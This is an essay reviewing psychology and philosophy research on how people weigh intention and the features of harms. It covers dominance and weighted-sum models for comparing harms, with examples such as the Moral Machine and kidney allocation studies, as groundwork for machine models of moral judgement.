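There is strong evidence that people judge harms by intention. To measure how much intention matters, Cushman wrote stories in eight settings, such as a carnival, a dentist's office and a sculpture class. Each setting had eight versions, one for each combination of the agent's belief, the agent's desire and the outcome. Volunteers on a website read eight stories, each with a different setting and combination, and answered the same question about each one on a seven-point scale. A separate group of 160 people answered each question.

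The table shows how much of the variation between versions of the same story each fact explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment does the agent deserve? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief had the largest effect on all four judgements. This suggests that people judging how wrong it was of Dan to hide the keys give more weight to whether he knew Maria would miss the wedding than to whether he wanted her to. Belief shifted the wrongness ratings about 1.7 times as much as desire did. The gap looks larger in the percentages because the share of variation grows with the square of the difference in ratings.

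The three facts mostly had separate effects that added up, which Cushman had not expected. Jenny's wish to burn her partner affected her blame as much when the partner escaped unhurt as when the partner got burned. According to the standard theories of blame at the time, people consider intention only after deciding that someone caused a harm, so Jenny's wish should have made no difference when her partner was unhurt.

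His third experiment complicates this result. It used the same stories, except that the victim now suffered the harm in every version. When Jenny failed to burn her partner, the partner picked up another piece of hot metal and got burned anyway. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness. Oddly, people blamed Jenny less for a failed attempt to burn her partner if the partner then got burned by other means than if nobody got burned.

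For example, in the car keys story, Dan hides the keys out of spite and Maria finds a spare. If she reaches the wedding, people would blame Dan for trying to stop her. If the car has a flat battery and she misses the wedding, they would blame him less, although he did the same thing with the same aim. Cushman explains the pattern with two mental processes. In the first, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the second, they start from an action and consider the agent's state of mind. People rely on the second process when there is no harm. When there is a harm but something else caused it, the first process leads them to conclude that the agent didn't cause it, so they blame the agent less.

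A program could not produce this result from features of the missed wedding alone, because the harm's severity, duration and reversibility are the same whether the keys or the battery caused it. The program would also need to record who caused the harm and let that change how much Dan's intention counts. Guglielmo makes a related criticism of Cushman's model, which treats causing a harm and the occurrence of a harm as a single input to blame. The third experiment shows that the two have different effects.

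The percentages depend on how strongly the stories contrasted each fact, so they are not fixed weights in people's heads. Cushman's stories also told readers what the agent believed and wanted, which people in real life have to guess. How much people care about these mental states may also vary by place. Kupfer and colleagues report a comparison by Barrett and colleagues in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did, though in every society the importance of mental states varied with the story. People over about 60 condemn accidents more than younger adults do, apparently because they are readier to see carelessness. The law has also changed in many places, which used to hold a dog's owner liable only if the owner already knew the dog was dangerous and now hold owners responsible for the first bite.

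There is also good evidence that the amount of harm affects blame. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes an experiment by Crockett and colleagues in which participants judged other people's choices between two options, one of which gave the chooser more money and a stranger more electric shocks. Participants blamed the chooser more as the number of extra shocks went up, and less as the extra money went up. The second finding is hard to explain with a model that includes only harms, because the money benefits the chooser and doesn't change the stranger's pain.

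Neither of these experiments provides evidence that people use duration or reversibility. Twenty shocks hurt more in total than ten, but they also go on for longer, so the shock experiment cannot separate severity from duration. No shock can be undone, so that experiment doesn't vary reversibility. Cushman's settings differ in how long the injuries last, because a broken ankle usually takes longer to heal than a punched nose. But he compared only versions of the same setting, so his results don't reflect these differences.

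A direct test would be easy to design. Readers could judge Dan in four versions of the story, in which Maria's sister either repeats the whole ceremony the following week or does not, and Maria either gets over the disappointment in a day or is still upset a year later. If reversibility matters in its own right, people should blame Dan less when the ceremony is repeated, even if Maria stays upset for just as long. Without such results, the case for the two features rests on philosophy and common sense, and using them in a model to explain human judgement amounts to a prediction that still needs checking.

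Other experiments point to features that none of the lists contain. *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011) reports five experiments on harms inflicted as a means to a greater good. People found these harms more permissible if the victim would have been at least as badly off without them. Among harms that met this condition, people were less tolerant of those that required direct physical contact. A model meant to reproduce human judgement may have to include contact, even though it is hard to see why it should matter morally.

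### Wrongs that seem harmless

Every feature so far describes a harm, so a model built only on these features has nothing to describe when an act harms nobody. In a story the psychologist Jonathan Haidt used in his research, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once, using protection. Haidt presents the act as harmless, but many people still condemn it. A program that searches only for harms would find none and fail to predict their judgement.

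Incest is only one example. According to moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with others, people moralise at least five areas of life: care, fairness, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Harm describes violations of care well, but it describes insulting the boss in private less well. A contest judge who favours a friend's entry may harm nobody if that entry would have won anyway.

Schein and Gray reply that people do see harm in such acts. In their theory of dyadic morality, people have a mental template for immorality, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient, and they judge an act immoral to the extent that it seems to fit. People apply this template intuitively, and culture affects what fits it. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark may think that they have damaged their family or their own future, whatever the story stipulates. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook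 chapter, makes the same argument and describes these perceptions of harm as intuitive and culturally flexible.

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected to an earlier version of this theory because it seems to imply that an act can offend people morally only if they believe it makes someone suffer. Researchers can test part of this strong claim by asking people how harmful they think morally offensive acts are.

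Landy (2016) did this in *Representations of moral violations*, in three studies with about 250 people each. He asked about "intrinsic harm", meaning harm that an act causes regardless of local customs. A punch in the face hurts everywhere, but eating steak with one's hands upsets other diners only where people object to it. The table gives the average ratings from his third study, on scales from 1 to 9.

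| Type of violation | Wrongness | Intrinsic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.25 | 5.77 |
| Fairness | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| Authority | 5.42 | 5.13 |
| Loyalty | 5.54 | 4.80 |
| Sanctity | 5.68 | 4.93 |

Both sides can find support in these ratings. People rated violations of loyalty and sanctity near the middle of the harm scale, so they did not regard them as harmless. But they rated sanctity violations as the most wrong of the five kinds and as less harmful than care violations. If perceived harm alone determined wrongness, the order in the two columns should be the same. Schein and Gray could answer that their template also includes the agent's intention and the victim's vulnerability, which may have differed between the acts.

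The ratings also don't show which judgement comes first. People may condemn an act because they see harm in it, or they may look for harm because they already condemn it. Landy found that political views and analytic thinking predicted both how harmful and how wrong people considered violations of authority, loyalty and sanctity. We would expect this result under either explanation.

Whether people perceive harm first or condemn first matters for a program, because a program has to find the harm before it reaches a verdict. If people perceive harm first, a programmer can add rules for the harms a particular community sees, such as damage to a family's honour. The program could then describe these harms by the usual features, although I find it hard to say how long damage to honour lasts or whether anyone can reverse it. If people condemn first, such rules would reproduce their verdicts for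 the wrong reason, and giving the program a second source of wrongness that does not involve harm would be more accurate.

The designer of an impartial machine must instead decide whether Julie and Mark have actually harmed anyone. The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi criticise Haidt for treating the story too simply. They draw on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, whose work suggests that every description of morality reveals the moral attitudes of the person who gives it. On this view, anyone who describes the story as harmless, or writes a rule that classifies it as harmful, is taking a moral position.

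Psychologists have also disagreed about whether intention counts for less when people judge disgusting acts than when they judge harmful ones. It clearly counts when someone gets hurt. In an example from Young and Saxe (2011), a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his partner receives far more sympathy than one who aims at his partner. Young and Saxe argued that the role of intention differs between moral domains, and early studies found that people took less account of it when judging disgusting acts. But Kupfer and colleagues report that the difference disappears in newer studies, which gave people the same information about intention in both cases. This was true even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. They suggest that earlier researchers confused disgust with moral judgement. Someone who sees a stabbing feels horror whether or not it was deliberate, but still wants to know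 if it was before condemning the attacker.

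## How can two harms be compared without a single score?

To condemn or excuse someone, a program often has to work out which of two harms is worse. Holmes notes that we forgive harms that prevent greater harms, and excuse bad outcomes when every alternative seems worse. Neither judgement requires a number. For example, to forgive a nurse for a painful injection, we have to believe that the disease is worse than the pain, but we don't have to know how much worse.

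A program could give each feature a numerical weight and add up the results, but someone would have to find the weights. Holmes's qualitative comparison doesn't need them, and it allows for his claim that many outcomes are incomparable. A program that gives every outcome a score can't treat any two as incomparable, because either one score is higher or the two are equal.

Two harms can be compared even if no single score measures both. The philosopher Ruth Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, calls two things incommensurable if no common scale of units can measure both precisely, and incomparable if nobody can compare them at all. Losing a friend and losing an umbrella are incommensurable because we have no unit for grief, but we can still say that losing a friend is worse.

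### Dominance

Dominance is a simple rule that ranks some harms without a score and leaves others unranked. It is standard in economics, and Holmes's own rule may differ from it. Write the profile of harm *a* on *k* features as (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ), where a higher value is always worse, for example more severe, longer or harder to undo. Then:

> Harm *a* dominates harm *b* if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every feature *i*, and *a*ⱼ > *b*ⱼ for at least one feature *j*.

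If one harm dominates the other, the program ranks it as worse. If their profiles are identical, it rates them as equally bad. Otherwise, each harm is worse than the other on some feature, and the program labels them incomparable.

Here are three variants of the car keys story, leaving out the wedding for now so that each contains a single harm.

| Feature | Dan hides the keys and returns them | Dan throws the keys in a river | Dan breaks Maria's wrist by accident |
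|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild | Mild | Serious |
| Duration | An hour | Three days, until she has new keys | Six weeks |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, Dan can at once | Yes, with a locksmith | No, it has to heal |
| Intended? | Yes | Yes | No |

The river dominates the returned keys because the two harms have the same severity and intention, but the river takes more of Maria's time and is harder to put right. The broken wrist is worse than the returned keys on the first three features, but Dan did not intend it, so those two harms are incomparable. The wrist and the river are also incomparable.

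If the program leaves intention out of the profile, the wrist is worst on every remaining feature. The program can then rank all three harms, with the wrist as the worst and the returned keys as the mildest.

Whether to leave out intention depends on the question. Chang points out that we always compare things with respect to some value, which she calls the covering value. "Which was worse for Maria?" and "Which does Dan deserve more blame for?" have different covering values, and intention matters only to the second. Blame is difficult to compare here because the agent's state of mind and the outcome both count, and they support opposite answers.

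Dominance uses only the order of the values on each feature, so nobody has to decide whether six weeks is a thousand times as bad as an hour, or how much pain is as bad as a day's delay. But it ignores how large the differences are. For example, dominance cannot rank 24 hours of agony against 25 hours of a mild itch, because the agony is worse on pain and the itch is worse on duration, even though anyone would choose the itch.

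Chang argues, against a common view, that two things can be comparable even when each is better than the other in some respect, and the itch example shows why. When a program using the dominance rule returns "incomparable", we should conclude only that the rule cannot rank the harms.

The rule can also rank two harms wrongly if the profile omits a relevant feature. For example, if the profile doesn't record whether the person taking the money is entitled to it, a traffic warden's fine of sixty pounds ranks as worse than a pickpocket's theft of fifty.

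### How often does one harm dominate another?

Suppose we draw two harms at random, and each feature varies continuously and independently of the others. Exact ties then have probability zero, and each harm has a one-half chance of being the worse one on any given feature. Harm *a* is therefore worse on all *k* features with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and so is harm *b*. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance that one of them dominates the other is

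2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ.

The chance that two such outcomes can be ranked is 1/4 with three features and 1/32 with six. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a program using six features could rank one or two of those pairs on average.

Adding a feature to the profile never makes two incomparable harms comparable, since each is still worse than the other on some feature. Recording physical contact or entitlement may bring a model closer to what people care about, but it also leaves more pairs of harms that the model cannot rank.

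The features of real harms are correlated, however. Serious injuries tend to take longer to heal and to be harder to undo. Suppose that every feature follows a bell curve (jointly, a multivariate normal distribution) and that every pair of features has a correlation of one half. Apart from scale, the differences between two harms on the *k* features then behave like *Z*₁ − *Z*₀, *Z*₂ − *Z*₀, ..., *Z*ₖ − *Z*₀, where the *Z*s are independent draws from one bell curve. The first harm is worse on every feature exactly when *Z*₀ is the smallest of the *k* + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(*k* + 1). The second harm is equally likely to be worse on every feature, so the chance that one harm dominates the other is 2/(*k* + 1).

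| Number of features | Chance of dominance, independent features | Chance of dominance, correlation of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 2/7 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2/11 |

The chance still falls as features are added, but far more slowly.

Coarser scales also make dominance more common. If the program records six independent features only as "yes" or "no", and both values are equally likely, two harms tie on about half of the features. One then dominates the other in about 32% of pairs, compared with 3% on continuous scales. Coarse scales also settle the comparison between the itch and the agony. If both last "about a day", they tie on duration and the agony dominates. MoralDM's comparisons by order of magnitude rest on a similar idea. But the programmer has to choose the cutoffs. If "long" begins at a month, a harm of 31 days ties on duration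 with one of thirty years and is worse than one of 29 days.

A program also often has to compare versions of the same event, such as losing the car for an hour or for three days. These harms are not random draws, and they differ on only one or two features. One would have to count cases in real stories to know how often dominance gives an answer in practice.

### Outcomes with several harms

With the wedding back in the story, Dan's act leads to two harms. Dominance extends naturally to outcomes like this:

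Outcome X is at least as bad as outcome Y if we can pair every harm in Y with a different harm in X that is at least as bad on every feature. X is worse if, in addition, X has a harm left over or one of the pairs is unequal.

Suppose that in X Maria loses her car for the afternoon and misses the whole wedding, while in Y she loses it for an hour and misses only the speeches. We compare the longer loss of the car with the shorter one, and missing the whole wedding with missing the speeches. X is worse in both comparisons, so we can judge it worse overall without comparing the loss of a car with a missed wedding.

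Each harm can belong to only one pair, because otherwise a single broken wrist would count as at least as bad as a hundred broken wrists. The program therefore has to search for a complete pairing rather than take the first match it finds for each harm. Suppose X contains a broken wrist and a large bruise, and Y contains a sprained wrist and a small bruise. If the program pairs the broken wrist with the small bruise, only the large bruise is left to pair with the sprain, and the sprain may be worse. Pairing the broken wrist with the sprain and the large bruise with the small one works. Standard matching algorithms find a complete pairing whenever there is one.

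The rule assumes that an extra harm makes an outcome worse. *Christopher Tollefsen* (2024), an online discussion from the University at Buffalo, raises the matching assumption about goods as an objection to Tollefsen's claim that goods are incomparable: a bundle of goods is better than only some of those goods. This assumption is hard to reject when everything happens to one person.

The pairing rule is more controversial when the harms fall on different people. The philosopher John Taurek, whose argument *Incomparable Numbers* discusses, would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but he did not reason this way about people. He argued that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as when one person dies. The pairing rule matches one of the five deaths with the single death, leaving four unmatched, and so ranks the five deaths as worse. It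 therefore implies, contrary to Taurek, that the number of people harmed matters, even though it doesn't add up the harms.

Its position also leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose one person loses a leg in outcome X, and a million people have a headache for an hour in outcome Y. The lost leg can be matched with only one of the headaches, and no headache is as bad as the lost leg, so the outcomes are incomparable. The same would be true if there were only two headaches, even though the lost leg is surely worse than both together.

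A programmer could let one great harm match several small ones, but deciding how many would reintroduce numbers. Or the programmer could give some harms a higher rank, so that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a leg. Chang defends such comparisons between "higher" and "lower" goods. But injuries range fairly smoothly from headaches to lost legs, and the programmer would have to choose where in that range the higher rank begins.

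Another weakness of the rule is that its results depend on how the program divides up events. One version of a story might record a week without a car as a single harm, while another records it as seven harms of a day each. The single harm is worse than any of the seven but can be matched with only one of them, so the program would class the two versions as incomparable, even though they describe the same week. Harms can also interact. If two people each lose an eye, the list of harms may match the list for one person losing both, but only the person who loses both is blind.

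### Incomparable, on a par or hard to tell?

So far, "incomparable" has meant that a rule fails to rank two harms. Holmes's claim that outcomes are incomparable in real life is stronger. Philosophers usually defend such claims with the small-improvement argument, but for harms a small worsening is easier to use. Suppose we ask which is worse for Maria, missing her sister's wedding or breaking her wrist.

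1. Neither the missed wedding nor a wrist that takes six weeks to heal is worse than the other.
2. A wrist that takes six weeks and a day is worse than one that takes six weeks.
3. The slower wrist is still not worse than the missed wedding.
4. If the missed wedding and the six-week wrist were equally bad, anything worse than that wrist would also be worse than the missed wedding.
5. Therefore they are not equally bad.

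If the argument works, neither harm is worse than the other, and they are not equally bad. To conclude that they are incomparable, we also have to assume that better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and thinks it is false. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

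Chang argues that such things are comparable by using a series of small steps. The argument starts with a sore wrist that lasts a day, which is clearly less bad than missing the wedding and so comparable with it. The injury then gets slightly worse, in a single respect at each step, until it is the broken wrist. If no step of this kind can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the broken wrist is comparable with the missed wedding too. The small-improvement argument has already ruled out the three usual relations, so there must be a fourth.

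The weak point is the assumption that a small change cannot make two comparable harms incomparable. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does, and comparability may be lost in the same gradual way. Still, it is hard to believe that one more minute of itching could make an itch and an agony incomparable, as dominance implies. The agony dominates when both last 24 hours, but the two become incomparable if the itch lasts a minute longer.

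Another reply to the small-improvement argument is that one harm is worse, but we don't know which. If two large jars of coins look about equally full, adding one coin to the left jar doesn't help us tell which has more, but one of them may well have more. On this view, the third premise has no support, because we know only that we are not confident that the slower wrist is worse than the missed wedding.

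The comparison with coins is imperfect because we could count the coins, whereas nobody knows what to count for the wrist and the wedding. Maria might be unable to say which was worse even after living through both. A defender of the reply can rightly answer that a fact may exist without a method for discovering it, but this makes the hidden ranking hard to tell apart from no ranking.

In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff thinks that both sides misunderstand the question, and that we are free to accept or reject incommensurability depending on which conception of morality we want to embrace. This suits someone designing a machine, who has to adopt some conception of morality anyway. Someone modelling human judgement has less freedom, because the model should leave harms unranked only where people do.

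*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) describes two people to a language model by one or more past acts and asks which person is morally better. The prompts say that the model "MUST make a choice", so it cannot answer that neither is better. The model also reports its confidence, but low confidence could mean either that it cannot tell who is better or that neither person is. An experiment with human readers could offer "neither, and they are not equal" as an answer, then supply more detail about the two harms. If people chose that answer only because they lacked information, they should choose it less often as they learn more.

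Some evidence suggests that people's sense of how far apart two wrongs are is unstable. Geiser (2022) reports four experiments with 2,931 people, one of which used the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. People recommended more similar amounts of condemnation when they considered the worse offender first, and also when they had to say which offence was "less" wrong instead of "more" wrong. A fixed score for each offence would not predict this. The finding concerns the size of the gap, though, and people's judgement of the gap could vary even if they always judged Weinstein's conduct to be worse. That pattern would favour a model that ranks harms without measuring how bad each one is.

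### When a program has to act

A program that only judges stories can report that neither harm is worse overall and list the ways in which each is worse. A machine that has to act must choose an option. It can begin by discarding every option that leads to a worse outcome than another option. Often several options will remain, none better than the others.

Chang argues that nobody can justify a choice between truly incomparable options, so it matters a great deal whether such options exist. The blog post *Incomparability Implies Nihilism* goes further and argues that the ripple effects of our actions make the idea of incomparability untenable. The pairing rule shows how these effects could prevent a comparison. The further a program traces the effects of an act, the more harms it has to match, and failing to match even one leaves the two outcomes unranked.

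Grant (2014) argues in *Judging Without Scales* that when judges decide hard cases, there is a range within which either decision is reasonable, though in a sense arbitrary. The range can be wide, because even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice. If he is right, a machine may reasonably pick any of the remaining options.

However, the machine should take its earlier choices into account. Suppose its current plan would leave Maria with a wrist injury that takes six weeks to heal. It switches to a plan in which she misses the wedding instead, because neither outcome is worse. Then, for the same reason, it switches to a plan that would leave her with a wrist injury that takes six weeks and a day to heal. This outcome is worse than that of the original plan. To prevent this, the machine can keep a record of the options it has turned down and refuse any option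 that is worse than one of them.

The machine still needs some way to make the first choice. The programmer could have it choose the reversible harm, which leaves room to correct a mistake. But reversibility would then decide every case in which the features favour different choices, so the programmer would in effect have given it an enormous weight. Doing nothing by default is no more neutral, since it selects whichever harm would happen without intervention.

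If there is time, the machine can ask Maria. If one harm is worse for her and the machine can't determine which, she may know. If neither is worse, she still has the best claim to decide, because it is her wrist and her sister's wedding. When the harms would fall on different people, none of them has that claim. Taurek suggested tossing a coin to choose between saving one stranger and saving five, which at least gives each person the same chance.

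## Can the weight of each feature be learned from people's judgements?

The main alternative to the dominance rule scores each harm by multiplying each of its feature values by a weight and adding the results. A program can estimate these weights from people's choices.

Write *f*(*a*) for the profile of harm *a* and *w* for the list of weights, so that the score of *a* is *w* · *f*(*a*) = *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ. People disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so statisticians usually use the scores to predict a probability. In the logistic model,

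> P(a person judges *a* worse than *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as the score of *a* rises above the score of *b*.

Suppose we rate severity and duration from 0 to 3, and intention as 0 or 1. Dan hiding Maria's keys on purpose might have the profile (1, 1, 1), and Dan breaking her wrist by accident might have (3, 3, 0).

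| Weights (severity, duration, intention) | Score of the hidden keys | Score of the broken wrist | Predicted share who judge the wrist worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 95% |
| (1, 1, 5) | 7 | 6 | 27% |

With severity and duration weighted at 1, the order reverses when the weight of intention passes 4.

To fit the model, a program searches for the weights that make people's answers most probable. One comparison isn't enough to determine them. If 27% of people judge the wrist worse, the weights (1, 1, 5) fit perfectly, but so do (2, 0, 5), which ignore duration. To choose between them, we would have to ask about two harms that differ only in duration. Such pairs can be hard to find because the first two features are correlated.

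Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged but raises the 95% in the table to 99.8%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently people answer, and only the ratios between weights show which features matter more.

If all the weights are positive, a harm that dominates another also has the higher score. The two methods therefore differ only on pairs that dominance leaves unranked, and the ranking of those pairs depends entirely on the weights.

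### Fitting weights to the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online game about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. A typical session has 13 dilemmas. In each, the car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the player chooses who survives. The game has twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors and cats. Pedestrians may be crossing legally or against a red light. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

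Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these answers to fit a weighted sum. They first replaced the characters with abstract features, so that a girl counts as young and as female. This turned 24 counts, of characters and of circumstances such as a red light, into 18 features. Each outcome's score is the weighted sum of the survivors' features, and the difference between the two scores gives the probability that the player makes the car swerve.

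Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one player. Kim and colleagues addressed this by assuming that each player's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country. The program estimates the group averages and the individual weights together, so each player's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. It also estimates how the weights are correlated across players. If people who place a high value on saving infants also tend to place a high value on saving pregnant women, a player's answer about infants is evidence about both weights.

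The method was tested on groups of 4 to 128 players, drawn from a sample of 10,000. The program learned from each player's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved steadily as the groups grew. A version that treated every player separately did not improve, since it could learn nothing about one player from another.

They also compared a model that had a weight for each kind of character with one that had a weight for each abstract feature. The model with abstract features predicted people's answers better, which is some evidence that features generalise better than character labels when data are scarce.

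In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted several such models to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained each model on 80% of the decisions and tested its accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All characters have the same weight | 57.1% |
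| One weight for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each kind of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six features for the type of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

No model could get close to 100%, because players disagree about the same dilemma. The neural network can learn almost any way of combining the inputs, so its score roughly indicates how well any model could do with them. The weighted sums do very well by that standard. They also do well when trained on only as much data as a large laboratory experiment would provide, whereas the network needs roughly 100,000 decisions to overtake them.

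But a model that predicts well on average can still be far off on particular dilemmas. In one dilemma, the car will hit a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally unless it swerves and hits a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of players saved the woman. The model with weights for swerving and illegal crossing predicted 41%, because both counted heavily against her. Most players apparently disregard traffic rules when choosing between a person and a cat.

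Agrawal and colleagues found this error by looking for dilemmas where the network did much better than the weighted sum. They then added features for the type of dilemma, including one for people against animals, which nearly closed the gap. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020) develops this into a general method for finding principles that a simple model has missed. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger found a similar result with simulated players in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020). When the players did not fit the assumptions of the kind of group model that Kim and colleagues used, neural networks predicted better than that model.

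None of this shows how much people care about severity, duration or reversibility, because every harm in the Moral Machine is a death. The weights in these studies measure which victims people would rather save. Learning weights for the features of harms would require collecting judgements about many kinds of harm.

### Do people have stable weights?

The method also assumes that each person gives the features stable weights. If someone's answers change from week to week, a model fitted one week may misrepresent their judgements the next.

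Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with choices between two patients who both need the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, which had 52 participants after exclusions, people almost never changed their minds about the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three.

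A logistic model can accommodate these changes. If a person's weights give two patients nearly equal scores, the model predicts that she will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Boerstler and colleagues found that, as the model predicts, people were less consistent on the controversial pairs when their estimated scores for the two patients were closer. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

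It would be a bigger problem if the weights themselves changed. To check, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the predictions. Predictions from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while predictions for two different people agreed on 73%. The real gap is probably larger, because the models of different people could be fitted to all of their sessions. Some disagreement is inevitable with only sixty answers. To allow for this, the researchers simulated participants who always followed the same fixed list of rules, and those participants' models agreed 89% of the time.

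Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. I don't think it is, because the simulated participants never waver. A person with fixed weights who wavers over close cases would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time.

A later study by the same group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person's sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. At least some people's weights therefore seem to drift, since random wavering would affect sessions two days apart as much as sessions two weeks apart. The models' predictions were least accurate for the least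 stable participants, and their errors for these people grew over time.

Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others fluctuated in no clear direction. Suppose Maria takes account of five features in her first session and two in her last. The first session is a better guide to what she values if she dropped the other three because she was bored, but the last is better if she thought about them and decided they were unfair to use. We can't tell which happened from her choices alone. A psychologist can model the change, but the designer of a machine has to decide whether it should follow her earlier or later judgements.

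### Thresholds and rough weights

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people in the United States explained their choices between kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. Some cared whether a patient had any children but not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others thought waiting time mattered only once a patient had waited about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

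An ordinary weighted sum cannot represent a judgement that a patient's first child matters more than the second, because each child adds the same amount to the patient's score. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first learns an "editing rule" for each feature, which might turn the number of children into "none" or "some", and then combines the results. In kidney decisions, these models predicted choices as well as earlier models or better. For harms, a similar rule could treat every injury that heals within a day as equally short.

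Many of the people interviewed said that assigning weights to features came closest to how they decided, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. This may be enough for some comparisons. Suppose Maria says that intention matters more than severity, but less than twice as much. The broken wrist is two points more severe than the hidden keys and also lasts longer, so it has the higher score for any weights that fit her statement, even though dominance could not rank the two harms. A program could use rough statements like Maria's to rank more pairs than dominance can, and still leave a pair unranked when different possible weights would rank it differently.

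These explanations may not be accurate. Keswani and colleagues note that participants often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Four of the 20 also changed their minds during the interview, for example about whether a patient's children should count.

### Can a feature change sides?

Moral particularism is a more radical objection to fixed weights. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, defines it as the view that no moral principle is truly general, in the sense of holding for all people in all places and times. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, argues that a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a single weight for duration, because the weight may be positive in one story and negative in another.

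The version of the car keys story in which Maria has been drinking seems to be an example. Normally, every extra hour Dan keeps her keys makes his behaviour worse, but here giving them back after an hour would be worse than keeping them all night.

A defender of fixed weights can reply that a longer duration still counts against Dan, because each extra hour is a small loss for Maria. It only appears to count in his favour because we have left the possible crash out of the sum.

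This reply works less well for other features. Suppose Dan hides the keys as part of a birthday treasure hunt. His pleasure in watching Maria search for them makes the game a little nicer. But if he hides them out of spite, his pleasure in watching her search makes his behaviour worse. Most people would think better of him if he took no pleasure in it, so the pleasure isn't a small good that her distress outweighs.

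Statisticians have a standard way to represent such reversals. They add an interaction term, which multiplies two features together. Let *p* be 1 if Dan enjoys Maria's search and *s* be 1 if he acts out of spite, and let part of the score for how badly he behaves be

> −*p* + 3*s* + 2*ps*.

In the treasure hunt, *s* is 0, so Dan's pleasure lowers the score by 1. If he acts out of spite, the interaction term adds 2, so his pleasure raises the score by a net 1.

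We also need interactions for reasons unrelated to particularism. A plain weighted sum adds the same amount for an extra day of agony as for an extra day of itching. Multiplying severity by duration would be more sensible, because it makes the extra day of agony count for more.

Interactions are hard to learn because there are so many possible ones. With *k* two-valued features there are 2ᵏ combinations, and a model that includes every interaction has to learn 2ᵏ numbers, including a constant. That is 8 numbers for three features, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. The 12.5 million decisions that Agrawal and colleagues used would average about twelve for each combination of twenty features. Such a model also loses the main advantage of general features, because it can assign any score to any combination, so what it learns about one combination doesn't help it score a combination it has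 never seen.

A programmer can limit the model to interactions between two features, which for twenty features leaves 210 weights and a constant. This ignores more complicated interactions, which sometimes matter. Agrawal and colleagues found that people strongly prefer to save humans over animals, except when all the humans are criminals. A particularist will expect exceptions to that exception, and also morally relevant circumstances that are not among the *k* features.

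*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) considers another way to reduce the number of questions people must answer, which is to choose each question based on the answers so far. How much this helps depends on whether the program's assumptions about people's preferences are correct and on how much their answers vary. The method is therefore least reliable when a feature's weight changes with context, as particularists expect it to.

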